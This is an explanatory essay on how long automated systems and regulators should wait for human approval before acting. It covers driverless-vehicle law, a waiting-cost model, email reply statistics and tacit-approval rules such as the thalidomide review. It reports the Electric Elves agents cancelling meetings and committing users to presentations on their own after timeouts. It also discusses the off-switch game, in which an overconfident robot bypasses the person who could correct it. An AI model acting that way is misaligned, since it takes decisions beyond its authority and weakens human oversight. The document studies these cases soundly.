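The KBA's *Automated / Fully Automated Driving* describes two routes to approval for Level 4 vehicles, one national and one through the EU's small-series scheme. The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that by late April 2026, almost five years after the law was passed, no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. It said it had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions.

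About 15 test projects were running buses or shuttles in German cities in spring 2026. Another project, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, had finished earlier that year after 58 months. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen aimed to start robotaxi services for business customers in Germany during 2026.

Tests of these vehicles provide little evidence about whether remote supervision works, because a Level 4 test permit requires permanent monitoring by an on-site supervisor who can override the vehicle (AFGBV, section 16(3)). That supervisor sees the road directly and can respond within seconds. Nobody has yet shown in regular German service how long a stopped vehicle waits for a remote supervisor, or how many vehicles a remote supervisor can handle.

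Section 1l of the Act requires an official evaluation of the law. The parliamentary briefing of May 2026 takes its evidence on the law's weaknesses from two studies, a position paper from the inspection association TÜV and statements from industry, but not from an official evaluation. The most common complaint in these sources is the lack of internationally harmonized rules, which makes it hard to sell vehicles outside Germany. The briefing cautions that the studies often report industry opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the studies, from the research network innocam.NRW, suggests that national rules may be less of a problem for Level 4, because a ride service can make money within one country.

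Companies also fear that the federal states will apply different procedures when they approve operating areas. The transport ministry published common assessment criteria in 2024, but only as a recommendation. The public transport association VDV considers regular driverless service possible in principle under existing law. It objects that an update meant only to improve comfort could trigger a new assessment of the whole system, and wants an exemption for updates that do not affect safety. Deciding which updates qualify is difficult, because a change that makes braking gentler for passengers also makes the vehicle take longer to stop.

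## When to stop waiting

A stopped driverless shuttle can wait all afternoon for its supervisor, but it may be blocking a road the whole time. Many systems likewise have no deadline that forces them to fall back, but every minute they wait does some harm. They need a timeout that balances the harm of waiting against the harm of acting without an answer.

### The cost of a timeout

Suppose a software agent is preparing a document and asks its user which of two budgets to include. A colleague can't continue until the document is ready, so each minute of waiting causes a loss of c. If the agent falls back to picking a budget itself, it will sometimes pick the wrong one, and the average loss over right and wrong guesses is D.

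Let S(t) be the chance that no answer has come t minutes after the request. With a timeout of T minutes, the agent pays c per minute until the answer or the timeout, whichever comes first, and pays D if there is still no answer at T. The expected cost is:

C(T) = c × ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt + D × S(T)

The integral is the average number of minutes spent waiting, because the agent is still waiting at minute t with probability S(t).

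Now consider whether to wait one more minute. It costs c. The response hazard, h(t), is the chance per minute that an answer arrives now, given that none has arrived yet, and an answer saves D. Another minute is therefore worthwhile if h × D is more than c:

keep waiting while h(t) > c/D

Differentiating the expected cost gives the same result. The derivative is C′(T) = S(T) × (c − D × h(T)), so a longer timeout lowers the expected cost as long as the hazard h(T) exceeds c/D.

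This rule accounts only for the next moment, so it can give the wrong answer. People have to read a question before they can answer it, so the hazard starts near zero, and an agent that applied the rule from the start would stop waiting immediately. The designer should instead find the times at which the hazard drops below c/D, calculate the expected loss for a timeout at each, and compare these with D, the loss from acting at once.

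If the agent sends a request at 11 p.m. to somebody who starts work at 8 a.m., the hazard of a reply is close to zero for nine hours and then jumps. The agent should act at once if D is worth one hour of waiting, but wait for the morning if D is worth 24 hours.

Asking also interrupts someone, which the formula leaves out. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for asking and another for the human's effort in checking. In the simpler model here, the agent should ask only if the benefit of asking with the best timeout, compared with acting at once, outweighs the burden of the interruption.

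### Two users with the same median

If a wrong budget is as bad as an hour of waiting (D/c = 60 minutes) and the user's median reply time is 10 minutes, the best timeout still depends on how the reply times are spread around that median.

If reply times are exponentially distributed, the chance that no reply has arrived halves every 10 minutes. The hazard, which is the reply rate given no reply so far, stays at 0.069 per minute. This is about four times the threshold of 1/60 = 0.017, so the agent should never time out. On average, it will wait 10/ln 2 = 14.4 minutes for a reply.

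For a second user, S(t) = 10/(10 + t). Half of this user's replies also come within 10 minutes, but the slow ones take much longer. The hazard is 1/(10 + t), which falls to 1/60 after 50 minutes. The best timeout is therefore 50 minutes, with an expected loss of 10 × ln 6 + 60 × 10/60 = 27.9 minutes.

| Timeout | Expected cost, exponential replies | Expected cost, S(t) = 10/(10 + t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
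| Act at once | 60 min | 60 min |
| 10 min | 37.2 min | 36.9 min |
| 50 min | 15.9 min | 27.9 min |
| 100 min | 14.5 min | 29.4 min |
| 1 day | 14.4 min | 50.2 min |
| Never | 14.4 min | Infinite |

The two users are almost indistinguishable at a timeout of 10 minutes, and a designer who knew only the median could easily pick the wrong policy for one of them. For the second user, the average wait grows without limit as the timeout increases, because the slow replies, though rare, take long enough to keep raising the average. Waiting somewhat too long adds little time, though. A timeout of 100 minutes adds only 1.5 minutes compared with the best one.

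### Why silence predicts more silence

After 50 minutes without a reply from the exponential user, the median remaining wait is still 10 minutes, because the chance of a reply in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. For the second user, the median remaining wait after t minutes of silence is 10 + t minutes, so it reaches an hour at 50 minutes, when the agent should give up.

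This happens when the agent can't tell which kind of situation it is in. Suppose half of requests reach users at their desks, whose median reply time is 5 minutes, and half reach users who are out, whose median is 2 hours. The hazard is constant within each group. After 30 minutes, 1.6% of the first group's requests are still unanswered, compared with 84% of the second group's, so there is a 98% chance that a user who hasn't replied is out. That user's hazard hasn't changed, but the agent now has strong evidence that it was low from the start.

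The formula 10/(10 + t) is a mixture of this kind. It arises when each person replies at a constant rate, and those rates are exponentially distributed across people with a mean of one reply per 10 minutes.

### How quickly people answer messages

Email records give some idea of which curve is more realistic. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási (2005) examined one email user's replies and found that the density of reply times fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time. That tail is even heavier than the second user's, whose density eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the time.

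Barabási explained the pattern with a model in which a person keeps a short list of tasks, always does the one with the highest priority, and replaces it with a new task of random priority. Most tasks get done almost immediately, but a low-priority task can sit on the list for a very long time. A list of two tasks is enough to produce the heavy tail. If the person does tasks in the order they arrived, or at random, very long waits become exponentially rare. In this model, a long silence means the request has a low priority, and more important tasks may keep arriving.

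In *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalyzed the same records, covering 3,188 university accounts over 83 days. They rejected the inverse pattern and found that reply times fitted a combination of two log-normal distributions much better (the logarithm of a log-normal time follows a bell curve). The larger peak was typically at about an hour and the smaller at about two days.

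They also pointed out that the records don't show which emails are replies. If someone receives a message and emails the sender about something else three days later, the analysis counts this as a three-day reply time. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, distinguished this interval from the "real" waiting time, which starts when the user first sees the message. The real waiting time may be a better measure of how people manage their tasks, but an agent waiting for a reply is delayed for the whole interval, including the hours before anyone sees its message.

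The dispute matters less for choosing a timeout than it seems to. The hazard of a log-normal distribution also declines eventually, so under either account a long silence makes a reply less likely to come soon. However, a log-normal distribution has a finite mean, so waiting without a timeout has a finite expected loss, though possibly a large one. If the distribution has two peaks, the hazard could rise again after a lull, and an agent with a high D might then do best to wait for the second group of replies.

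In a much larger study, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) analyzed 187 million emails between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users, using subject lines to identify actual replies. The most common reply time was 2 minutes and the median was 47 minutes. More than 90% of replies came within a day, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. If reply times were exponentially distributed with the same median, the mean would be only 68 minutes, and fewer than one in a billion replies would take longer than a day.

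These figures imply that the hazard averaged roughly 1.5% per minute over the first 47 minutes. If exactly 10% of replies were still to come after a day, it averaged about 0.12% per minute for the rest of that day. With D/c = 60 minutes, the threshold is 1.7% per minute, so the agent should give up before 47 minutes if the hazard keeps falling after its early peak. If D/c is instead one day, the threshold is 0.07% per minute, and waiting through most of the first day is reasonable.

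Emails received at night or on weekends got slower replies. Teenagers had a median reply time of 13 minutes, and older users took longer. On days when people received more email, they replied to a smaller fraction of it, though no more slowly. An agent that sends its user twenty questions a day may therefore still get quick answers, but to a smaller share of its questions.

Kooti and colleagues measured reply times only for messages that received a reply, and only between pairs who had each replied to the other at least five times. Even a few unanswered requests change the best policy. If one in twenty of the exponential user's requests never gets an answer, the hazard falls as silence continues, because the request is more and more likely to be a lost one. The best policy changes from waiting indefinitely to timing out after 59 minutes, and the expected loss rises from 14.4 to 20.4 minutes.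 Since any real request can get lost, nearly every system that loses something by waiting should have a timeout.

### A rule for unknown reply times

A newly installed agent has no record of how fast its user replies, so it has to decide when to stop waiting without knowing how long a reply will take. Computer scientists study this kind of choice as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last can either rent skis each day or buy them once. Waiting for the user corresponds to renting, and switching to the fallback corresponds to buying.

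The standard rule is to wait until the waiting cost equals D, then fall back. With D/c = 60 minutes, that means a timeout of an hour:

- If the answer comes within the hour, the agent has paid only for the wait. With hindsight, it could not have done better.
- If the answer would have come later, the agent has paid for 60 minutes of waiting plus D, a total of 120. With hindsight, it would have acted at once and paid 60.

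The agent therefore never loses more than twice what it would have lost with the best choice in hindsight. No other fixed timeout has a better guarantee. If the timeout is 30 minutes and the answer would have come at minute 31, the agent loses 90 when it could have lost 31. If the timeout is 90 minutes and the user never answers, the agent loses 150 when it could have lost 60.

The rule also does well in the two examples, although it doesn't use the users' reply times. For the exponential user, the average loss is 15.1 minutes, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. For the second user, it is 28.0 minutes, compared with 27.9.

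Choosing the timeout at random improves the guarantee on average. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) gives the best achievable ratio as e/(e − 1), or about 1.58 instead of 2. The random timeout falls between zero and the standard timeout, with later times more likely. But *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) reports that the random rule has a considerable chance of doing much worse than the fixed one. In the budget example, the agent would fall back within the first minute about 1% of the time. If the answer came a moment later, the agent's total loss would be around sixty times the minimum possible. A designer who cares more about bad outcomes than averages has good reason to prefer the fixed timeout.

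Knowing just the mean reply time μ can improve the ratio beyond what randomness alone achieves. According to *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018), the ratio becomes 1 + μ/(2B(e − 2)), where B is the purchase price, provided that μ is less than about 0.84 B. With a mean reply time of 14.4 minutes and B = 60, the ratio is 1.17.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had software agents handle some of its office tasks, and soon found that waiting forever and timing out after five minutes could both go badly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each user had an agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for a presentation, order lunch and post the user's location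 on a web page. Friday contacted the user through a workstation window, a phone or a handheld computer with GPS.

Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but the other attendees might already be waiting in the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples what its user would want and when the user preferred to be asked. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up at meetings and wasted their time because no answer came. The researchers therefore added a timeout of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

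- One Friday wrongly canceled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the timeout forced it to make a decision.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by 5 minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, after the timeout left it to rely on what it had learned from a few examples.

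The timeout directly caused the second mistake and contributed to the fourth. Users took an average of 5 minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on the handheld computer and about two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If response times are exponentially distributed, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, 37% of workstation answers, 92% of handheld answers and nearly all answers about presentations would arrive after a five-minute timeout.

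#### Passing control back and forth

The researchers replaced the single timeout with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences in which the agent can ask the user, take the decision back, or change the arrangements to allow more time. For a meeting, Friday might ask the user, postpone the start by 15 minutes if no answer comes, keep waiting, and decide by itself only if the user still hasn't answered.

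Scerri and colleagues calculated each strategy's expected value from the likely quality of each party's decision, the probability of an answer at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the costs and benefits of postponement. Their results agree with the simpler model. If the hazard is constant and waiting costs don't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. For the meeting room, however, they assumed that waiting costs grew exponentially. The threshold c/D then rises until it exceeds even a constant hazard, so Friday must eventually decide.

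Postponing a meeting to give the user more time to answer is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is very unlikely to answer won't use the extra time and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. No single number of postponements is best in every case, because each further delay of the same meeting annoys people more than the previous one.

The table gives the calculated values of four strategies, in arbitrary units where higher is better:

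| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses in the third column are enormous because the harm from waiting is assumed to grow exponentially. They aren't realistic estimates, and the ranking is more informative than their size. Asking the user helps a lot when they are nearby, but not at all when they are away and a roomful of people is waiting.

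The working system used a planning method called a Markov decision process to choose the best action for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting, which included the user's location. The system never allowed a fourth postponement. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. After the change, the agents didn't repeat any of the serious mistakes, although they sometimes asked a few minutes earlier than necessary.

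Friday did not always need complicated planning. When it ran an auction to find a presenter, the circumstances barely changed from week to week, so the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided. The short program closed the auctions at about the same time as the planner had when it was tested on records of three of them.

This is encouraging evidence from real use, but the developers were among the ten users and ran no control group. Some users adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, and the retrospective *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

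### Waiting in a safe state

Postponing a meeting temporarily reduces the harm from waiting. A safe state reduces it for longer by making c small. For the second user in the worked example, the best timeout is D/c − 10 minutes. If a safe state reduces c to a tenth of its previous value, the best timeout rises from 50 minutes to 590, almost ten hours. The average wait is longer, but the expected loss falls from the equivalent of 27.9 minutes of waiting at the original c to 5.1. If c is zero, the agent should never time out.

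Until a system reaches a safe state, its time budget can't exceed L − F, however favorable the hazard is. Within that limit, the best wait under the cost model may be shorter.

The cost c also has to include what other people lose, such as the minutes an ambulance spends stuck behind a waiting robotaxi.

For many software agents, waiting does little harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Fifteen of the 20 systems studied in detail could work in the background. These figures measure how long people will wait for the agent, so they are only indirect evidence of how long the agent can wait for a person.

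The way a program waits also affects how much computation it uses. *The Agent Board* (2026) compares three methods by the number of turns they take, where a turn is one call to the language model and the actions that follow. An agent that checks for an answer every 5 minutes over 8 hours uses 96 turns, and each takes more computation than the last because the model processes a growing history. An agent that keeps a single call open uses only one turn, but the call usually fails after some minutes. An agent that posts its question and suspends itself until the answer arrives uses two turns, however long the person takes. Suspension doesn't prevent the harm of a late result, but it makes waiting overnight practical.

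An agent can also look for the answer itself while it waits. In the model from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), each search carries a penalty and succeeds with a probability that depends on how many searches have already failed. A successful search saves the human's time and ends the wait. In one example, the agent stops searching after five failed attempts and just waits. If the penalty for submitting a question is small, the agent asks first and searches in the meantime.

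### When the agent misjudges the harm

The calculation depends on D, which the agent often has to estimate itself. If it doesn't realize that an action is harmful, it will think there is little to gain from waiting. It can then stop waiting soonest in the cases where human advice would help most.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to calculate the value of waiting for a human. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows the action's value to them, U, and switching off is worth zero.

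If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The gain over the better of the other two options is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off. The second is the harm it would risk by acting. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 9 − 3 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 9, a gain of 3, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

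The game doesn't model time, but its gain can serve as D in the waiting model. If c, the loss per minute of waiting, is 0.05, D/c is again 60 minutes, and with the second user's reply times the agent should wait 50 minutes. If the agent wrongly believes the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, it calculates D as 0.3, equivalent to 6 minutes of waiting. The hazard starts at 1/10 per minute, below the apparent threshold of 1/6, so the agent acts at once. It expects to lose the equivalent of 6 minutes of waiting by doing so, but the true expected loss is equivalent to 60 minutes.

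A robot that is completely certain about U has no incentive to wait, and it will bypass a person who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that too much confidence makes an agent hard to correct, while too little makes it ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

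Uncertainty alone doesn't always justify waiting, because the person's judgment also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the numerical example, if the person has the same chance of choosing wrongly whatever the stakes, waiting is better than acting at once only when that chance is below 25%, even if the delay itself does no harm. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person errs less often when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for waiting.

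*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. Neither extension prevents an agent with a wrong estimate of the harm from using that estimate in the calculation.

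Underestimating D can be worse than overestimating it by the same factor. With the second user's reply times and a true D/c of 60 minutes, an agent that underestimates D by a factor of four times out after 5 minutes, at an expected cost of 44.1 minutes. An agent that overestimates D by a factor of four waits up to 230 minutes, at an expected cost of 34.3 minutes. When D is uncertain and waiting does fairly little harm, a high estimate is safer than a low one.

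Designers can also exclude some decisions from the calculation. Users of the Electric Elves could forbid Friday from acting by itself in specified situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, and some forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. The planner then had to find the best strategy that obeyed these constraints, regardless of how much harm it estimated a mistake would do.

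## Rules that treat silence as approval

Governments also need a default for when officials don't answer an application by the deadline. Under deemed approval, an unanswered application counts as approved and the applicant can go ahead, while under deemed refusal it counts as rejected.

Deemed approval protects applicants from a slow or understaffed office. For example, a café owner waiting for a permit for outdoor tables could otherwise lose a whole summer's trade. Deemed refusal protects neighbors, patients and anyone else who might be harmed by something nobody has examined. It can also help applicants a little, because it gives them a decision to challenge in court.

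Suppose an authority receives 1,000 applications and would refuse 20 of them after a proper examination. For an application picked at random, approval is the better default unless a wrong approval does more than 49 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. But unanswered applications aren't a random sample, because difficult applications take longer. If 5% of the acceptable applications and half of the bad ones are still undecided at the deadline, 10 of the 59 unanswered applications are bad, and the threshold falls from 49 to about 5.

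### Thalidomide

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the Food and Drug Administration acted. The agency could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing.

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used in Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a new pharmacologist there who had reviewed only one before. Her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, according to her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

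Kelsey and two colleagues each found problems, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The chemist found mistakes in the translations of the German documents. The pharmacologist doubted that the animal studies showed much about toxicity in humans, because animals absorb thalidomide poorly. Kelsey, who was responsible for the medical evidence, found the clinical studies incomplete.

She declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Several times, the company sent more material and she asked for more evidence, the FDA historian John Swann says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and she later asked for evidence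 that it was safe in pregnancy.

The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to birth defects. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. The drug had harmed thousands of babies in Western Europe.

The decisive evidence arrived about 14 months after the application, so even a careful reviewer could not have found it within 60 days. Kelsey could restart the 60-day clock, and she kept the drug off the market by doing so repeatedly. Another reviewer might not have been willing to do that. The historian Cheryl Warsh told Scientific American that the company's representative had long lunches with FDA staff and that applications generally "just kind of got passed".

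Thalidomide reached some American patients anyway. The 1938 Act let companies distribute a new drug for testing but did not specify how to oversee the tests, as Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. Richardson-Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. Kelsey and her team then had to track down the doses, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*.

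The publicity helped pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which became law on October 10, 1962, according to the FDA. Since then, a new drug has needed the agency's explicit approval and can no longer go on the market just because a deadline has passed. The amendments also required companies to submit their clinical trial plans in advance.

Clinical trials can still begin without express approval. Under section 312.40 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". This is easier to defend than automatic approval for sale, because a trial involves a limited number of consenting people under medical monitoring, and the FDA can stop it after it starts. Before 1962, the agency might not have known about the trial at all.

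### What deadlines do to reviewers

Positive approval took time. The average FDA review lasted 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The next year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay for additional reviewers and the FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months.

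If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug does not automatically go on sale. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the agency instead risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. They used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month, the chance that a drug not yet approved would be approved.

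For urgent "priority" drugs, which have a six-month deadline, the hazard was eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. Standard drugs had a peak in month 12, which moved to month 10 when their deadline did. This is strong evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide. The drop afterward is less clear. For priority drugs, the hazard in month 8 was a twelfth of its peak, but in months 7 and 9 it was more than half its peak.

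Whether hurried decisions are also worse is harder to establish. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted drugs that later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label, or left the market for safety reasons. FDA economists found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

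| | Safety problems, approved near the deadline | Safety problems, other drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. With so few cases, a few corrections can change the result considerably.

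The 2012 analysis covered 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they compared them with drugs that had reached the same stage before deadlines existed. This suggests that the difference isn't only because difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers suspect that the final discussions about labels and risks suffer most.

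Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, on the FDA's side, dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the analysis omits obvious confounding factors and contains clear errors. With corrected data and additional factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's 2008 reply to the same opponents.

Evidence from outside that dispute suggests a real effect on safety. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals surge at the end of each month, before national holidays and in December. In a later summary, Cohen and colleagues (2021) report that December accounts for 18.6% of approvals across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines were associated with more hospitalizations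 and deaths. This result is also observational, but it doesn't depend on the disputed deadline data.

None of these studies tests deemed approval. Reviewers presumably face more pressure when a missed deadline means automatic approval, but a reviewer in doubt can refuse the drug. Carpenter and colleagues studied only approved drugs, so they could not tell whether deadlines also cause hasty refusals. They acknowledge that faster access to medicines might outweigh the harm.

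### Clocks and exceptions

Other laws still give silence an effect, but they differ in how an authority can gain time and what it can do afterward:

| Rule | Time allowed | How the authority gains time | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US mergers (Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, 1976) | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | A "second request" for documents extends the wait, usually until 30 days after the companies comply | The authorities can still sue after the merger |
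| EU service businesses (Services Directive, 2006, Article 13) | A reasonable period that the authority publishes in advance | One extension, with reasons, before the period ends | Countries can use another rule for overriding reasons of public interest, including the interests of third parties |
| Requests to French authorities (law of November 12, 2013) | Usually two months | The authority asks for missing documents | Exceptions include most financial requests, public order and national security |

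In the merger case, silence ends the waiting period but does not approve the merger. The Act expressly states that inaction by the authorities does not prevent a later challenge. Companies sometimes withdraw their notification and file it again to give officials another 30 days, because the delay may avoid a second request that would take much longer to answer.

Article 13(4) of the Services Directive makes approval the default when an authority doesn't respond in time. France went further with its 2013 law, which reversed a general rule that two months' silence meant refusal. The old rule still applies to many exceptions that ministries have added by decree, so an applicant has to find out whether silence means approval or refusal in their case.

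The share of applications that succeed through silence depends on the rule's purpose. US authorities make a second request in about 2% or 3% of notified mergers in a typical year, according to their annual reports to Congress. Most of the rest go ahead without a formal decision, but officials have had the chance to examine the file and have chosen not to pursue the case.

In 1998, the Flemish government told the European Commission that it issued few tacit environmental permits, and that authorities examined every request thoroughly because they knew the consequences of not responding. The government had an interest in saying so, and the court judgment that records the claim gives no figures. Even a reliable figure showing few tacit permits could mean either that officials decide promptly or that they refuse requests they can't finish reviewing in time.

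### Tacit environmental permits

The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Belgium* (2001, case C-230/00) limits what silence can authorize. The case concerned Flemish and Walloon rules for activities such as waste disposal and discharges into water. Under those rules, an application counted as refused if the first authority didn't decide, but as granted if the second-level authority didn't decide either.

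The Court ruled that tacit authorization was incompatible with five EU environmental directives. Four of them required authorization in advance, and the fifth required an assessment of a project's environmental effects before consent. Authorities therefore had to examine each request individually, but tacit authorization can be granted without any examination. Belgium did not dispute the breach, so the Court did not have to decide whether Flemish officials were as thorough as their government said.

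The judgment also cites an earlier ruling on the groundwater directive, which required an express decision, "either prohibition or authorisation", after each investigation, so silence can't serve as a refusal under that directive either. When the Commission later pursued Belgium for failing to comply, Environment Commissioner Margot Wallström said citizens could expect "proper and express consideration" of activities affecting them, according to *Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*, a notice on the proceedings.

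### The EU's energy permits

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed tacit approval for energy projects. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives authorities two years to authorize an electricity grid project, or up to three in extraordinary circumstances. If an authority does not reply in time, the step it was responsible for counts as approved. According to the impact assessment cited by Euronews (2026), transmission lines take 7 to 10 years to complete, and slow permitting causes more than half of the delays.

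Environmental decisions are exempt, which fits the Court's ruling. Countries whose legal systems do not recognize tacit approval are also exempt. Authorities must publish approvals granted through silence, which could show how common they are.

The proposal also gives officials three months to request missing documents for a grid project. After that, they can request more only if the project or its surroundings change materially. This stops an office from avoiding a decision by repeatedly asking for more documents. But Kelsey learned of the nerve damage five months after the thalidomide application, and a similar limit on drug reviews might have kept her from asking about it.

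The deadline is much shorter for small solar installations, batteries and recharging stations of up to 100 kW. If the local network operator doesn't answer within a month, the grid connection counts as approved, provided that the equipment stays within the capacity of the existing connection, which approval by silence doesn't increase.

Industry groups disagreed about the proposal. EREF (2026), which represents renewable energy producers, wanted binding tacit approval. Eurelectric (2026), whose members include network operators and project developers, wanted to replace it with a uniform three-month deadline for grid connections because these need an explicit technical check. According to the Council of the EU, tacit approval was also among the main subjects when member states' ambassadors discussed the package in May 2026.

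The provisional agreement between the Council and the European Parliament is weaker than the proposal. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU deal simplifies energy permits but raises security and heritage concerns*, it lets countries choose whether to introduce tacit approval, but only for intermediate steps. The final permit is not automatic, according to HuffPost Greece's *ΕΕ*. Both institutions must still endorse the agreement, and countries would then have 18 months to put it into national law.

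### When silence can count as consent

A reviewer's silence is weak evidence of their opinion unless they have received a complete file. Under the Services Directive, the response period starts only when the authority has all the documents. The authority must also acknowledge the application quickly, stating the deadline and, where relevant, that silence will count as approval. The applicant then has proof of the date, and officials can't later claim they didn't know the consequence.

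An authority that decides when a file is complete can delay the process. Under the Commission's proposal, the time limit for stand-alone energy storage starts when the authority acknowledges that the file is complete. The authority has 30 days to do so or ask for what is missing, but Article 16h states no consequence if it does neither. A safer design would start the time limit automatically after 30 days unless the authority had named a missing document.

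Reviewers also need a way to pause the deadline when they find a real problem. A single extension with written reasons, as in the Services Directive, is enough for an ordinary business permit. It would not have been enough for thalidomide, where each answer led to new questions. The case for limiting the number of pauses is weaker when the possible harm is more serious.

A mistaken approval need not be permanent if the authority can revoke it later. French authorities generally have four months to withdraw an unlawful decision that gives someone rights, including one granted through silence. The time limit protects applicants who have already hired staff or started building. But revocation works only if somebody notices the problem, and an office that was too busy to review the application may also be too busy to check what happened after the approval.

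Liability gives the applicant a reason to look for problems that the authority missed. Companies that merge after the waiting period know that a court could still make them separate at their own expense. Liability works best when the applicant knows more about the project than the official does and has enough money to pay for the damage.

Revoking approval or compensating victims could not have undone the birth defects thalidomide caused. Silence should therefore not count as approval where harm may be grave and irreversible, even if the application is complete and most applications like it are harmless. If the authority is too slow, lawmakers can give it more staff, as Congress did in 1992, or let applicants ask a court to order a decision.

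## What software agents do while an approval is pending

When a software agent's request for approval goes unanswered, the program around its language model, called a harness, determines what happens next. The model only writes text. The harness sends it requests, carries out the commands it writes, and holds some of them back until a person agrees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval of individual actions as they ran. A single programming task can trigger dozens of these approval requests.

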